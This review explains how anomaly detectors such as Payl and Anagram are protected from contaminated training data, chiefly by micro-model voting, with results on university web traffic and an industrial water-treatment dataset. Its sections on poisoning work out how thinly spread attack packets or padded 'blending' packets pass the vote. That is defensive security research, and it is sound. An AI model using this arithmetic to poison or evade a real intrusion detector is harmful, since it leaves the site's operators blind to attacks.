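# Cleaning the Training Data of Anomaly Detectors by Micro-Model Voting and Robust Statistics

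## Why anomaly detectors learn from data that nobody has checked

An anomaly detector is a program that learns a model of normal data and flags whatever departs from it. Security teams run these detectors, which they also call sensors, on network traffic and on the requests that programs make to an operating system. Engineers run them on readings from pumps, valves and tanks. Because a detector needs no description of an attack in advance, it can in principle catch one that nobody has seen before. But its normal examples usually come from a recording of whatever the system was doing, and if the recording contains attacks, the detector learns those as normal too. Two lines of work try to limit the damage. One cleans the recording first, for example by training many small models on separate stretches of time and having them vote on each item. The other fits the detector with robust estimators,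 which are statistics that a minority of bad points can move only by a limited amount.

### Training, scoring and the clean-data assumption

Training turns the recording into a model of normal data, which scores each new item by how strange it looks. The detector flags items that score above a threshold the operator picks and lets the rest pass.

Most methods assume that the training data holds normal items only. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, point out that practice rarely meets this assumption, since nobody knows the anomalies beforehand. They describe the training data as a mixture:

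P_train = (1 − ε) · P_normal + ε · P_abnormal

Here ε is the share of abnormal items. The detector should learn P_normal but is trained on P_train, and as ε grows, more of the training data falls in the regions where attacks lie. Published experiments mostly set ε between 0% and 20%. Across 57 datasets in ADBench, a standard benchmark collection, the median share of anomalies was 5%.

Attacks in the training data mainly weaken a detector's ability to catch similar attacks. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in time series, contaminated training sets with 2% to 10% anomalies and reports that the model typically mistakes later anomalies for normal data when they resemble the ones it trained on. If an exploit slips into the training data, the detector is therefore likely to miss that exploit and its close variants.

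Labeling the training data by hand would take too long. For *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers, which included about four million packets that carried content. At ten seconds per packet, one person would need about 11,000 hours to label them. The labels would also become outdated as normal traffic changed. In *Anomalous Payload-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Wang and Stolfo (2004) trained a detector on a university web server's August traffic and ran it on September traffic. It flagged 1.3% of the packets, compared with 0.09% when they trained it on the September traffic itself. The increase came mainly from harmless PDF uploads by students who were applying. Sites can't easily share the labeling work either, because normal traffic differs from site to site and contains private material. Wang and Stolfo erased their own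 recording for privacy reasons.

Two rates describe how well a detector does. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Cretu and colleagues had 100 hours of test traffic to one of their servers, www1, containing about 775,000 packets, 99 of which belonged to attacks. A detector that flagged 66 of those 99 and 775 harmless packets would have a detection rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only about one in thirteen of its alerts would be real. Calculating either rate also requires knowing which packets belonged to attacks, and Cretu and colleagues report their rates only for the kinds of attack they had found in the traffic.

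### Payl and Anagram

The main experiments on cleaning by vote use two network detectors, both of which read packets as n-grams, or runs of n adjacent bytes. A window of width n slides along the packet and collects them, so the word "index" yields the 3-grams "ind", "nde" and "dex".

Payl, the detector that Wang and Stolfo built, uses n = 1 and so looks at single bytes. For each port and each payload length it stores the average share of each of the 256 possible byte values, together with the standard deviation of that share. A new packet then gets the distance

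d = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / (sᵢ + α)

where xᵢ is the share of byte value i in the packet, mᵢ and sᵢ are the stored average and standard deviation, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A threshold of 256 gives each byte value, on average, one standard deviation of room.

An attacker can get around Payl by padding a packet until its byte proportions look ordinary. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, responded with longer n-grams, which capture the order of bytes as well. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 5-grams, far too many for anyone to estimate their frequencies, so the detector Anagram does not count. It only records which n-grams have occurred, in a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits that can show whether an item is in a set at the cost of an occasional false match. The score of a new packet is

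score = N_new / T

with N_new the number of its n-grams that never occurred in training and T the number of all its n-grams. Leaving out the counts made the detector more accurate as well as smaller. With 5-grams, and with both versions set to catch every attack, the version without counts flagged 0.006% of harmless packets and the version with counts 0.089%.

The same design makes Anagram fragile. If one attack packet gets into the training data, all of its n-grams enter the filter. The next copy of the packet then has N_new = 0 and scores zero, the most normal score possible, no matter how many harmless packets were in the training data. Ignoring rare n-grams would remove the attack but also about a third of the normal model, since that share of the distinct 5-grams in 90 hours of web traffic occurred exactly once. Wang and colleagues concede that the approach is "not tolerant of noisy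 training".

An average changes more slowly. After N packets, one more packet moves the average by 1/(N + 1) of the gap between them. Suppose a byte value normally makes up 2% of a payload, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and makes up 42% of an attack packet. The attack is then 40 standard deviations from the average. Adding one such packet to 10,000 normal ones hardly moves the average but slightly increases the standard deviation, so the next copy is still about 37 standard deviations away. If attacks make up one packet in a hundred, the distance falls below 10 standard deviations, almost entirely because the standard deviation has grown. A detector that uses averages therefore needs many examples of an attack before it treats it as normal, but fewer than the shift in the average alone would suggest. Wang and Stolfo saw this tolerance when they trained Payl on their unlabeled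 September traffic and then ran it over the same traffic. It still flagged packets of Code Red II, an internet worm that they had not known was there.

Cretu and colleagues trained both detectors on uncleaned traffic. Anagram caught none of the attack packets on any of the three servers. Making it more sensitive would not have helped, because an attack that scores zero stays below any useful threshold. When they gave it known attack content from the rules of Snort, a widely used signature scanner, it caught between 17% and 20%. Payl caught none on www1 and 40% on the second server. On the third it caught 64%, but it also flagged 64% of the harmless packets there, so its alerts carried no information. Payl's averages protected it less than expected from the arithmetic above, probably in part because Payl keeps a separate model for each payload length, so an attack of an unusual length has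 few normal packets to outweigh it. Attacks were rare in this traffic compared with the benchmarks, making up 0.013% of packets in the www1 test data.

### Accident, intent and timing

Contamination means abnormal items in the training data, whether they got there by accident or on purpose. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration errors, telemetry glitches and labeling noise among the accidental causes. The Code Red II packets were also accidental contamination, since the worm was targeting the web server rather than the detector. Poisoning is contamination that someone adds deliberately to change what the detector learns. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010) describes a dedicated attacker who manipulates the input stream until the sensor accepts malicious input as part of its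 normal model. Such an attacker chooses the content, amount and timing of the poison and may tailor them to the defense, so a method that handles accidental contamination well can still fail against poisoning.

The usual assumption is that the attacker can add data but cannot alter or delete what others have sent. This is reasonable for a public web server, since anyone can send it packets but no outsider can change other people's packets in the recording. If the attacker adds k items to N honest ones, the poison share is ε = k/(N + k), and all N honest items remain available to a defense. An intruder with write access to the stored data is a stronger opponent, because they can also alter or delete honest items.

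The timing of poisoned packets matters as much as their number. If the training data covers 300 hours, an attacker with 300 packets can send them all within one hour or send one every hour. Both methods poison the same share of the data, and Anagram, which ignores order and counts, learns the same model either way. But if the data is divided into 100 three-hour periods, the burst affects only one or two of them, while the spread-out packets affect all 100. A defense that compares periods with one another can flag the burst as unusual, but the spread-out packets look like traffic the site always receives.

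Cretu and colleagues expect attacks to cluster in time, and their method builds on this. A worm outbreak, for example, is intense and then fades as defenders quarantine, patch or filter the infected machines. The expectation is reasonable for worms, but much less so for an attacker who has studied the defense and is willing to wait. Cretu and colleagues treat that case separately and call it a long-lasting training attack.

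### Removing data or limiting its influence

Defenses that act before or during training fall into two families. Sanitization removes suspect items and then trains an ordinary detector on the remainder. Robust fitting keeps every item but changes the training so that suspect ones carry little weight. (Patra and Ben Taieb's own method belongs to neither, as it corrects the scores of a detector that has already finished training.)

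Masakuna and colleagues argue for removal because cleaned data can serve any detector, whereas a robust training procedure is specific to one kind of model, so an operator who changes the model has to redesign the protection. They also say that most robust methods need to know ε in advance, which nobody does in security work. Patra and Ben Taieb make that second complaint about both families, so it gives little reason to prefer removal. Removal also makes a yes-or-no decision about each item, and if it throws out a rare but legitimate one, the detector is likely to raise a false alert when a similar item appears later. Masakuna and colleagues openly accept this risk by assuming that anomalies in training data are harmful noise.

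### Contamination in present industrial detectors

Payl and Anagram are old, and one might hope that newer detectors hold up better. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven current methods on SWaT, a dataset from a water treatment testbed. After preprocessing it held 449,919 readings of 44 process variables, about 12% of them from periods of attack. Each detector trained on readings marked as normal, which the researchers had contaminated in one of three ways:

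- random injection, which adds attack readings drawn at random;
- similarity-targeted injection, which adds the attack readings closest to the center of the normal data;
- feature noise, which adds nothing and instead disturbs some of the normal readings.

An attacker who can only add data could use the first two, but the third requires access to the stored records. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training pool, and each setting ran with three random seeds. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alerts that are real, where 1 is perfect.

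| Detector | What it compares a reading with | F1, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | its own reconstruction of a 30-step window | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | density around its 20 nearest neighbors | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | angles to 10 neighbors | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | its own reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
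| Nearest neighbors | distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | a linear summary of the training data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | a histogram for each variable | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | eight clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | random splits of the data | 0.733 | 0.000 |
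| Minimum covariance determinant | the center and spread of a trimmed core | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that did best on clean data had the five largest drops in score. Random injection at just 1% lowered the nearest-neighbor detector from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads sequences, from 0.881 to about 0.440. Anagram and Payl showed a similar pattern. A method that scores a reading by its few nearest training points will treat an attack as normal if just a few of the training points near it are attack readings, while histograms and linear summaries spread each reading's influence over the whole set. Feature noise did little harm, though Ozbek and colleagues tried only one fairly small magnitude.

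The study's design biases the measured losses in both directions. Most of the detectors used a random split of the readings, so an injected attack reading could come from moments before or after a test reading of the same attack. This probably exaggerates the losses of the neighbor-based methods. On the other hand, Ozbek and colleagues reset every threshold using clean, labeled validation data, which an operator with unchecked data does not have. They also used only one dataset.

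The small losses at the bottom of the table may also understate the harm an attacker could do. None of the three strategies adapts to the detector under attack. Two of them add data, and at low budgets the more deliberate one, similarity-targeted injection, often did less harm than random injection. PCA lost only 0.045 here, but Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and others in which poison designed for the purpose distorted PCA-based detectors.

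## Voting by models trained on separate time slices

If attacks cluster in time, comparing one period with the others should expose them. Cretu and colleagues used this idea to build a cleaning method that needs no labels. They cut the recording into consecutive periods, train a small model, called a micro-model, on each, and test every packet against all the micro-models. If an attack occurred only on one Tuesday afternoon, the micro-models from all other periods contain no trace of it and should flag it. *Data Sanitization* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007) presented the first version, with results for the web server www1. *Casting out Demons* (2008) added two more servers.

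### From slices to two models

The method works with many kinds of detector. Ciocarlie requires that the detector be able to train on a continuous stretch of data, produce a self-contained model from it, and use that model to classify a new item as normal or abnormal. The procedure has six steps.

1. Cut the training data into N consecutive slices of equal length. With 300 hours of traffic and three-hour slices, N is 100.
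2. Train the detector on each slice separately. This produces the micro-models M₁ to M_N.
3. Test every packet Pⱼ against every micro-model. Record Lⱼᵢ = 1 if micro-model Mᵢ flags the packet and Lⱼᵢ = 0 if it accepts the packet.
4. Combine the N results into a score between 0 and 1, where wᵢ is the weight of micro-model Mᵢ and W is the sum of all weights:

   SCORE(Pⱼ) = (1/W) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Lⱼᵢ

5. Keep the packet if its score is at most V, the voting threshold. Otherwise remove it.
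6. Train the detector on the packets that remain to get the sanitized model, and on the removed ones to get the abnormal model.

The sanitized model then screens live traffic for anomalies. The abnormal model describes the data the vote rejected, and other sites can use it to clean their own data.

Cretu and colleagues tried two sets of weights. In simple voting every weight is 1, so the score is the share of micro-models that flag the packet. In weighted voting the weight is the number of packets in the slice, so a micro-model trained on a busy period counts for more. Suppose three micro-models are trained on 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 packets, and only the first flags a packet. The simple score is 0.33 and the weighted score is 0.80, so at V = 0.35 only weighted voting removes the packet. Weighted voting did slightly better on www1.

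The packets in step 3 can come from the recording that trained the micro-models or from a second one. A second recording suits a site that cannot store weeks of raw traffic. That site can train each micro-model as traffic arrives, then delete the packets and keep only the much smaller models. Cretu and colleagues consider a second recording the worst case for their method and used one in their main experiments.

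For Anagram, the detector that stores the byte sequences (n-grams) it has encountered, Cretu and colleagues train both models and then delete from the sanitized model every n-gram that the abnormal model also contains. Without this extra step, a single attack packet that the vote missed would add all of its n-grams to the sanitized model.

### The premises and their hard cases

The vote can work only if each attack appears in few slices, micro-models flag attacks absent from their own slices, and regular traffic recurs in most slices. Each of these conditions fails in some realistic cases.

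Voting relies on the premise that attacks appear in few slices. Cretu and colleagues concede that their assumptions may not hold during a denial-of-service flood or while a worm as aggressive as Slammer is spreading. They suggest that unusually high or low entropy in the data might reveal such periods, but they left that analysis for later. In simple voting, though, a short outbreak does little harm however intense it is, because two days of attack traffic affect only 16 or 17 of the 100 slices and the other micro-models still flag the worm. A worm that lingers at a low level for weeks because some infected machines never get patched is harder to handle.

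A longer recording helps when micro-models vote, because extra hours without a given attack add micro-models that flag it. If a single detector trains on the whole recording, each extra hour is another chance for it to learn an attack as normal, a danger that Cretu and colleagues also point out.

Voting can fail to remove attacks whose bytes resemble normal traffic, because it relies on clean micro-models to flag them. If an attacker pads a packet to get around Payl, every micro-model is likely to accept it, including those whose slices never contained it. Ciocarlie describes "blending" attacks of this kind that evaded Payl whether it modeled single bytes or pairs. The vote keeps such packets even when nobody has poisoned the training data. Removing them would hardly help, because the sanitized model is also a Payl model and would probably accept them too. Cleaning can restore sensitivity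 that a detector lost to contamination, but it can't enable the detector to flag differences it doesn't measure.

The premise about regular traffic is the weakest of the three, in part because harmless traffic can violate it. For example, a billing job might send unusual requests once a month. A 300-hour recording covers twelve and a half days, so the job appears in at most one slice. If it does appear, the other 99 micro-models flag it, the vote removes it, and the detector raises a false alert when the job next runs. Voting produces the same result for this job as for an attack that happened once. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the first version of their method and warned that losing rare but legitimate events might increase false positives.

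They also see an advantage in removing rare items. Cookies and submitted web forms contain random strings that will never occur again, and a model that stores them grows without learning anything about the site. This argument holds for cookies but not for the billing job, which will run again. A newer method that doesn't use time has the same problem. Masakuna and colleagues track how well an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input, reproduces each item during the early rounds of training. They remove items whose reproduction histories have few close neighbors, whether or not those items are harmful.

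By the same arithmetic, a nightly backup would also be at risk of removal, since it occurs in only 12 or 13 of the 100 slices. Most occasional traffic survives the vote because the detector scores each packet as a whole. In the experiments, Anagram flagged a packet only when more than about 40% of its n-grams were new. A request made only at night will usually pass if it shares most of its bytes with daytime requests. The vote removes content that is both infrequent and mostly unlike the site's other traffic.

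Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2007) tested how many slices the vote needs in *STAND*, a technical report that came between the two papers. They used only some of the 100 micro-models for www1, starting at a random position, to clean Anagram's training data with weighted voting and V = 0.45.

| Micro-models in the vote | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 100% |
| 75 | 0.12% | 100% |
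| 50 | 0.13% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.16% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 100% |

With a single micro-model, the vote removes every packet that looks unfamiliar to a model trained on three hours of traffic. The resulting sanitized model was so narrow that it flagged nearly everything, which makes its perfect detection rate worthless. Ten micro-models were enough to avoid this. Detection dropped with 25, probably because they covered only 75 hours. An attack that is rare over 300 hours can be common within 75, and at this threshold it needs to appear in only about 14 of the 25 slices to pass the vote.

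### When poison passes the vote

The number of slices that an attacker needs follows directly from the score. Suppose that an attack occurs in a share p of the slices and that the vote is unweighted. Assume also that every micro-model whose slice contained the attack accepts it and that all the others flag it. Then

SCORE = 1 − p

and the vote keeps the attack when 1 − p ≤ V, that is, when

p ≥ 1 − V.

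Cretu and colleagues state that the defender needs 1 − V to be greater than the largest share of micro-models that any one attack is likely to poison.

With 100 slices and V = 0.35, the boundary is 65 slices. If an attack appears in 40 slices, the other 60 micro-models flag it, so its score is 0.60 and the vote removes it. An attack in 70 slices has a score of 0.30, so it stays, and the sanitized model learns it as normal. Cretu and colleagues tested the extreme case by putting an attack packet in every slice, and the vote did not remove it.

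An attacker can defeat the vote with very little poison. Anagram gives an exact copy of a training packet a score of zero, so one attack packet in a slice is enough to poison that slice's micro-model. At the rate of its test period, www1 would receive about 23,000 packets per three-hour slice, or 2.3 million in 300 hours. Sixty-five attack packets, one in each of 65 slices, would make up about 0.003% of them. If the site cleans a second recording, the attacker needs at least one more packet there. Putting 10,000 copies in a single slice uses about 150 times as much poison but fails, because the other 99 micro-models still flag them. The poison share ε is therefore a poor measure of the danger to this defense.

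The condition p ≥ 1 − V is a simplification, and the real boundary can lie on either side of it. Let a be the share of poisoned micro-models that accept the attack, and b the share of clean micro-models that accept it. The score is then

SCORE = 1 − a·p − b·(1 − p)

and, as long as a is greater than b, the attack passes when

p ≥ (1 − V − b) / (a − b).

The simple condition is the case a = 1 and b = 0. It fits Anagram well when the attacker repeats the same packet. Payl works with averages, so a few attack packets may not be enough to make a micro-model accept the attack. If only 80% of the poisoned micro-models accept it, the attacker must poison 82 of 100 slices instead of 65. An attack that resembles normal traffic requires fewer poisoned slices because some clean micro-models accept it too. If all the poisoned micro-models and 30% of the clean ones accept it, 50 slices are enough. If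 65% of the clean ones accept it, it passes without any poisoning.

Under weighted voting, the attacker needs a share of the training packets rather than a share of the slices. If the 40 busiest slices hold 65% of the traffic, an attack that appears only in those slices passes a weighted vote at V = 0.35, although a simple vote would remove it. The attacker can also make slices busier by adding packets, which don't have to contain the attack. If all slices are equally busy to begin with, multiplying the traffic in 40 of them by 2.8 has the same effect. On www1 that would take around 42,000 extra packets in each of those slices, which an operator might well notice. Cretu and colleagues measured a slight advantage for weighted voting, but on traffic in which, as far as they knew, nobody was trying to exploit the weights.

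The formula also treats the attack as one fixed item. With a 40% limit on new n-grams, an Anagram micro-model accepts any packet if at least 60% of the packet's n-grams were in its training slice. Variants that share this much content therefore count as the same attack, and an attacker can spread them over the slices. If variants share less, training on one does not help another pass the vote.

Lowering V makes poisoning harder but also removes more legitimate traffic. At V = 0.15, the vote removes a packet if as few as 16 of 100 micro-models flag it, so an attack must appear in at least 85 slices to stay in the training data, and so must any distinctive harmless content. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) uses micro-models to find fraud cases mislabeled as legitimate, and credits Cretu and colleagues with what seems to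 be the first such vote. Tittelfitz warns that majority voting may be too aggressive and that requiring all models to agree may not be aggressive enough. The thresholds that Cretu and colleagues favored for Anagram, from 0.15 to 0.45, are stricter than a majority vote. They found these values by trial, and later work chooses both the slice length and V automatically.

### Results on three university servers

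The main test used the 500 hours of traffic from three servers at Columbia University. The www server hosted the computer science department's home page along with search and directory scripts, www1 led to students' home pages, and lists ran the department's mailing lists. Cretu and colleagues trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours, used them to clean the next 100 hours, trained the sanitized model on what was left, and tested it on the last 100 hours. They then swapped the two 100-hour blocks and repeated the procedure.

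The attacks were real ones found in the traffic. There were four kinds, all against phpBB, a program for running web forums. The test data contained 99 attack packets for www1, 70 for www and 81 for lists. In the table, FP is the false positive rate and DR is the detection rate, both in percent.

| Detector and training data | www1 FP | www1 DR | www FP | www DR | lists FP | lists DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
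| Anagram, uncleaned | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Anagram, sanitized | 0.10 | 100 | 0.34 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Payl, uncleaned | 0.84 | 0 | 6.02 | 40 | 64.14 | 64.19 |
| Payl, sanitized | 6.64 | 76.76 | 10.43 | 61 | 2.40 | 86.54 |

Anagram detected none of the attacks before cleaning and all of them afterwards, as one would expect from a detector that can miss an attack because of a single example in its training data. The increase in false alerts on www1 was small, from 544 to 776 in the first version of the study, so 99 of the sanitized detector's 875 alerts were real. On www the false positive rate grew from 0.01% to 0.34%, or roughly 2,200 false alerts for 70 real ones. An operator would have to check more than 30 alerts, on average, to find an attack packet.

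Payl's results are much less impressive. On www1, it caught 76 of the 99 attack packets after cleaning, but its false positive rate rose almost eightfold to 6.64%, which would flag about 51,000 harmless packets. The first version of the paper prints 70,392, which does not match its own percentage. On www, both the detection rate and the false positive rate increased, and the ratio of the first to the second, which Cretu and colleagues call the signal-to-noise ratio, fell slightly from 6.64 to 5.84. They say Payl missed attacks because the packets resembled the site's normal byte proportions, and conclude that cleaning is necessary but not sufficient.

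The apparent exception is lists, where Payl's false positive rate dropped from 64% to 2.4%. Cretu and colleagues traced the difference to a single packet length. Payl keeps a model for each length, and without cleaning, its model for 161 bytes caused many false alerts. The vote removed the training packets of that length, so Payl fell back on the nearest model, for 178 bytes, which happened to fit better. That improvement depends on how Payl handles missing lengths, and there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

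Cretu and colleagues also injected known worms into the traffic, including Code Red, Code Red II and two other exploits. After cleaning, the detectors recognized every instance. However, each worm appeared in only a small fraction of the micro-models, so the test met the conditions the method was designed for.

Some of the false alerts after cleaning are avoidable. If a server answers a request with "File Not Found", the request is probably not part of the site's normal use. Ciocarlie collected the error pages of www1 with a crawler that altered links at random. Before the vote, she removed all requests that had received one of these pages. About 6% of the responses in one day were errors. In a test on about 85 hours of traffic, this filter reduced the false alerts from 181 to 120. She notes that it isn't reliable as an attack filter, because a server may respond normally to an attack that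 succeeds.

### How far the results can be trusted

The experiments cover only three servers in one department, which all received the same four kinds of forum attack, and the injected worms add just a few more kinds. All the attacks in the main comparison seem to have been rare enough across the slices for the vote to remove them. The results are therefore evidence that voting removes short-lived contamination from this kind of traffic, but they give little indication of how often real contamination is short-lived.

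Cretu and colleagues also chose V to maximize detection, which they could do because they knew which packets were attacks. An operator cleaning unlabeled data doesn't have that information. This is probably a limited problem for Anagram, which performed well over a fairly wide range of thresholds on www1. Still, the table gives results for a well-chosen V, and a site that has to guess may do worse.

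A more basic problem is that the rates cover only known attacks, and nobody knows all the attacks in 500 hours of real traffic. This kind of evaluation is least likely to reveal poison spread thinly across many slices. If an unknown attack had been present in most of the slices, the vote would have kept it, the sanitized model would have accepted it, and Anagram's detection rate would still have been 100%.

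Later research has not settled how the vote compares with the alternatives on network traffic. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) discusses a related approach, in which an ensemble of one-class classifiers removes outliers before training. A newer method, which trains on all the data but uses separate loss functions for suspected outliers and normal items, consistently did better, particularly on tabular data. But the paper also notes that these methods had not been designed or evaluated specifically for network intrusion detection.

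Cretu and colleagues summarize their results as a fivefold increase in the average detection rate. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches a plain average over the two detectors and three servers:

before: (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 40 + 64.19) / 6 = 17.4%

after: (100 + 100 + 100 + 76.76 + 61 + 86.54) / 6 = 87.4%

The ratio of 5.03 is arithmetically correct but describes neither detector. Anagram started at zero, so no ratio exists for it, while Payl's average roughly doubled, from 34.7% to 74.8%. Payl's starting figure also includes the uninformative 64% from lists. The factor of five is not a reliable guide to the gain for a different detector, which depends on how easily contamination makes that detector miss attacks and how well the detector separates attacks from normal traffic once its data is clean.

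### Checking alerts on a shadow server

Even with Anagram's false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises hundreds of alerts within a few days, most of them false. Cretu and colleagues propose checking them automatically with a shadow server, a copy of the protected server that runs with extra safeguards, such as checks on whether network data has taken control of the program. The detector sends packets that look normal to the ordinary server and diverts the rest to the shadow server. If a diverted packet triggers a safeguard, it was an attack and the system raises an alert. Otherwise, the shadow server answers the request, and the user only waits longer. Since false positives would then no longer need human attention, Cretu and colleagues speak of a "false false positive problem".

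The safeguards make the shadow server slow, so the cost depends on how much harmless traffic the detector diverts. If l is the normal response time, O the slowdown factor of the shadow server and f the false positive rate, the average response time is

l′ = l · (1 − f) + l · O · f.

Cretu and colleagues calculated the average response time with two existing sets of safeguards, STEM and DYBOC. Attack packets are too rare to matter to this average. STEM slows the Apache web server by a factor of about 44, while DYBOC slows it by at least 20% but needs the program's source code. The average response times with STEM are as follows, in multiples of the normal time.

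| Detector in front of the shadow server | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all traffic diverted | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Anagram, uncleaned | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Anagram, sanitized | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Payl, uncleaned | 1.36 | 3.59 | 28.58 |
| Payl, sanitized | 3.86 | 5.48 | 2.03 |

(For the sanitized Anagram on www, Cretu and colleagues print 1.462. The formula gives 1.1462, so a 1 has probably dropped out.)

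With Anagram in front, the average request takes between 4% and 15% longer, which many sites could accept. With Payl, it takes two to five and a half times as long, so only the lighter DYBOC safeguards would be practical. With those safeguards, the sanitized Payl adds a delay of at most about 2%.

These averages obscure long delays for some requests. A diverted request takes 44 times as long, so a page that normally loads in 50 milliseconds needs more than two seconds. False positives fall on the rare but legitimate content that the vote removed, so the monthly billing job would be slow every month. The figures are also estimates. Cretu and colleagues took the slowdown factors from earlier publications and worked out the shadow server's verdicts from the attacks they already knew about, rather than measuring the combined system under load.

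The shadow server must also keep its state in step with the real one, since a request that changes a database must have the same effect on either path. Its safeguards recognize only certain classes of attack, so a packet that steals data without triggering any of them will look harmless. The shadow server would remove some of the attacks but none of the other abnormal items, so Cretu and colleagues advise against using it alone to clean training data.

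For a site whose training data contains thinly spread poison, the main limitation is that the shadow server checks only the packets that the detector flags. If an attack has passed the vote, the sanitized model accepts it, and later copies go straight to the ordinary server.

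## Setting the slice length and threshold, and keeping the model current

The researchers chose the three-hour slices and the values of V in those experiments by trial and error, using attacks they already knew about. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009) tried to derive both settings from the unlabeled traffic itself. (Cretu, Cretu-Ciocarlie and Ciocarlie are the same researcher.) They also let the model follow changes at the site by adding new micro-models and dropping old ones. A detector needs these updates to run for months, but a patient attacker can use them to get attack data into the model.

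### How long a slice should be

Short slices limit how many micro-models an attack can contaminate. If an attack lasts six hours in a 300-hour recording, three-hour slices let it contaminate at most three of the 100 micro-models, and the others flag it. With 100-hour slices there are only three micro-models, and an attack that straddles a boundary contaminates two of them. Only the third flags it, so its score is 0.33, which is below the threshold of V = 0.35, and the attack stays in the training data.

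A slice also has to be long enough for its micro-model to learn what the site normally receives. A model trained on ten minutes of night traffic covers only a few kinds of request and will probably flag much of the next day's traffic. If most micro-models are like this, ordinary requests get high scores and the vote discards them.

Ciocarlie tried a range of slice lengths on the server www1, with Anagram as the detector. Three hours worked best for thresholds between 0.15 and 0.45, and at 0.45 anything from three to twelve hours worked equally well. Much longer slices produced only a few micro-models, which resembled one another, so voting no longer separated unusual packets from usual ones.

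The automatic method ends a slice once new content arrives at a steady rate. It cuts time into ten-minute windows and calculates, for each window i,

rateᵢ = rᵢ / Nᵢ

where rᵢ is the number of distinct n-grams that occur for the first time in window i, and Nᵢ is the number of distinct n-grams since the slice began, including that window. In the experiments n was 5. The first window always has a rate of 1, because everything in it is new. If a later window brings 1,500 new n-grams and the slice has now accumulated 60,000, the rate is 0.025.

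After each window, the method fits a straight line to the last ten rates. It treats the traffic as settled when the line's slope is between −0.01 and 0.01 and the standard deviation of the ten rates is below 0.1. The slice then ends, the count resets to zero, and the next slice begins. Since the rule needs ten rates, no slice can be shorter than 100 minutes.

Slices on www1 lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 21 minutes. On lists, the mailing-list server, the average was 2 hours and 20 minutes. The 300 hours of training traffic therefore gave about 126 slices on www1 and 128 on lists.

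These averages are close to the three hours that Ciocarlie had found by hand, but this is weaker support for the rule than it seems, because some of the agreement comes from the formula. Suppose that no n-gram ever repeats in a steady stream, so a detector could learn nothing from it. Every window then brings the same number of new n-grams, the rates run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the slope drops below the limit after sixteen windows, or 160 minutes. Under the rule, this traffic would count as settled too. When traffic is steady, slices will end after roughly 100 to 160 minutes almost regardless of what the site receives, so it is not surprising that the results for two quite different servers were within two minutes of each other. The rule produces reasonable slices for these servers, but meeting it is weak evidence that a micro-model has learned enough.

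### Choosing the threshold from the scores

The automatic choice of V starts from the scores that the vote gives to the packets. Let P(V) be the number of packets that the vote keeps at threshold V. P(0) counts the packets that every micro-model accepts, and P(1) counts all packets. Only the packets between these two are in dispute, so Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues rescale the count to cover them alone:

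p(V) = (P(V) − P(0)) / (P(1) − P(0))

This is the share of disputed packets that the vote keeps. A good threshold should be low, to exclude attacks, and should still keep most of the disputed packets, since most of them are presumably harmless. The method therefore picks the V that maximizes

p(V) − V.

Suppose a site has 10,000 packets and all micro-models accept 9,800 of them. Of the other 200 packets, 150 score 0.05 or less and 50 score above 0.9. At V = 0.05, the vote keeps 150 of the 200, so p(V) is 0.75 and p(V) − V is 0.70. Raising V to 0.5 keeps no additional packets and lowers the difference to 0.25. The method therefore selects 0.05, the lower edge of the gap between the two groups. On the real servers, it selected 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists.

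The height of the maximum is also informative. If the scores of the disputed packets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p(V) equals V and the difference is zero everywhere. No threshold is then better than another, because the scores have no gap at which to cut. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues read a low maximum as a sign that the slices have the wrong length, that the detector is not sensitive to the differences in the data, or both. They want the system to report this to the operator instead of continuing silently, but they don't say how low is too low. A high maximum shows only that the packets form two groups, not whether the rejected group consists of attacks or of monthly billing jobs.

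### Automatic and hand-set parameters compared

The comparison used Anagram and the same forum attacks as before. Both rates are in percent.

| Settings | www1 false positives | www1 detection | lists false positives | lists detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.07 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Set by hand | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Fully automatic | 0.16 | 92.92 | 0.10 | 100 |

Automating the settings did not worsen results on the lists dataset. On www1, the automatic version missed about seven of the 99 attack packets and raised roughly 465 more false alerts in 100 hours. That is a modest loss in performance for an operator who has no labeled attacks to tune against.

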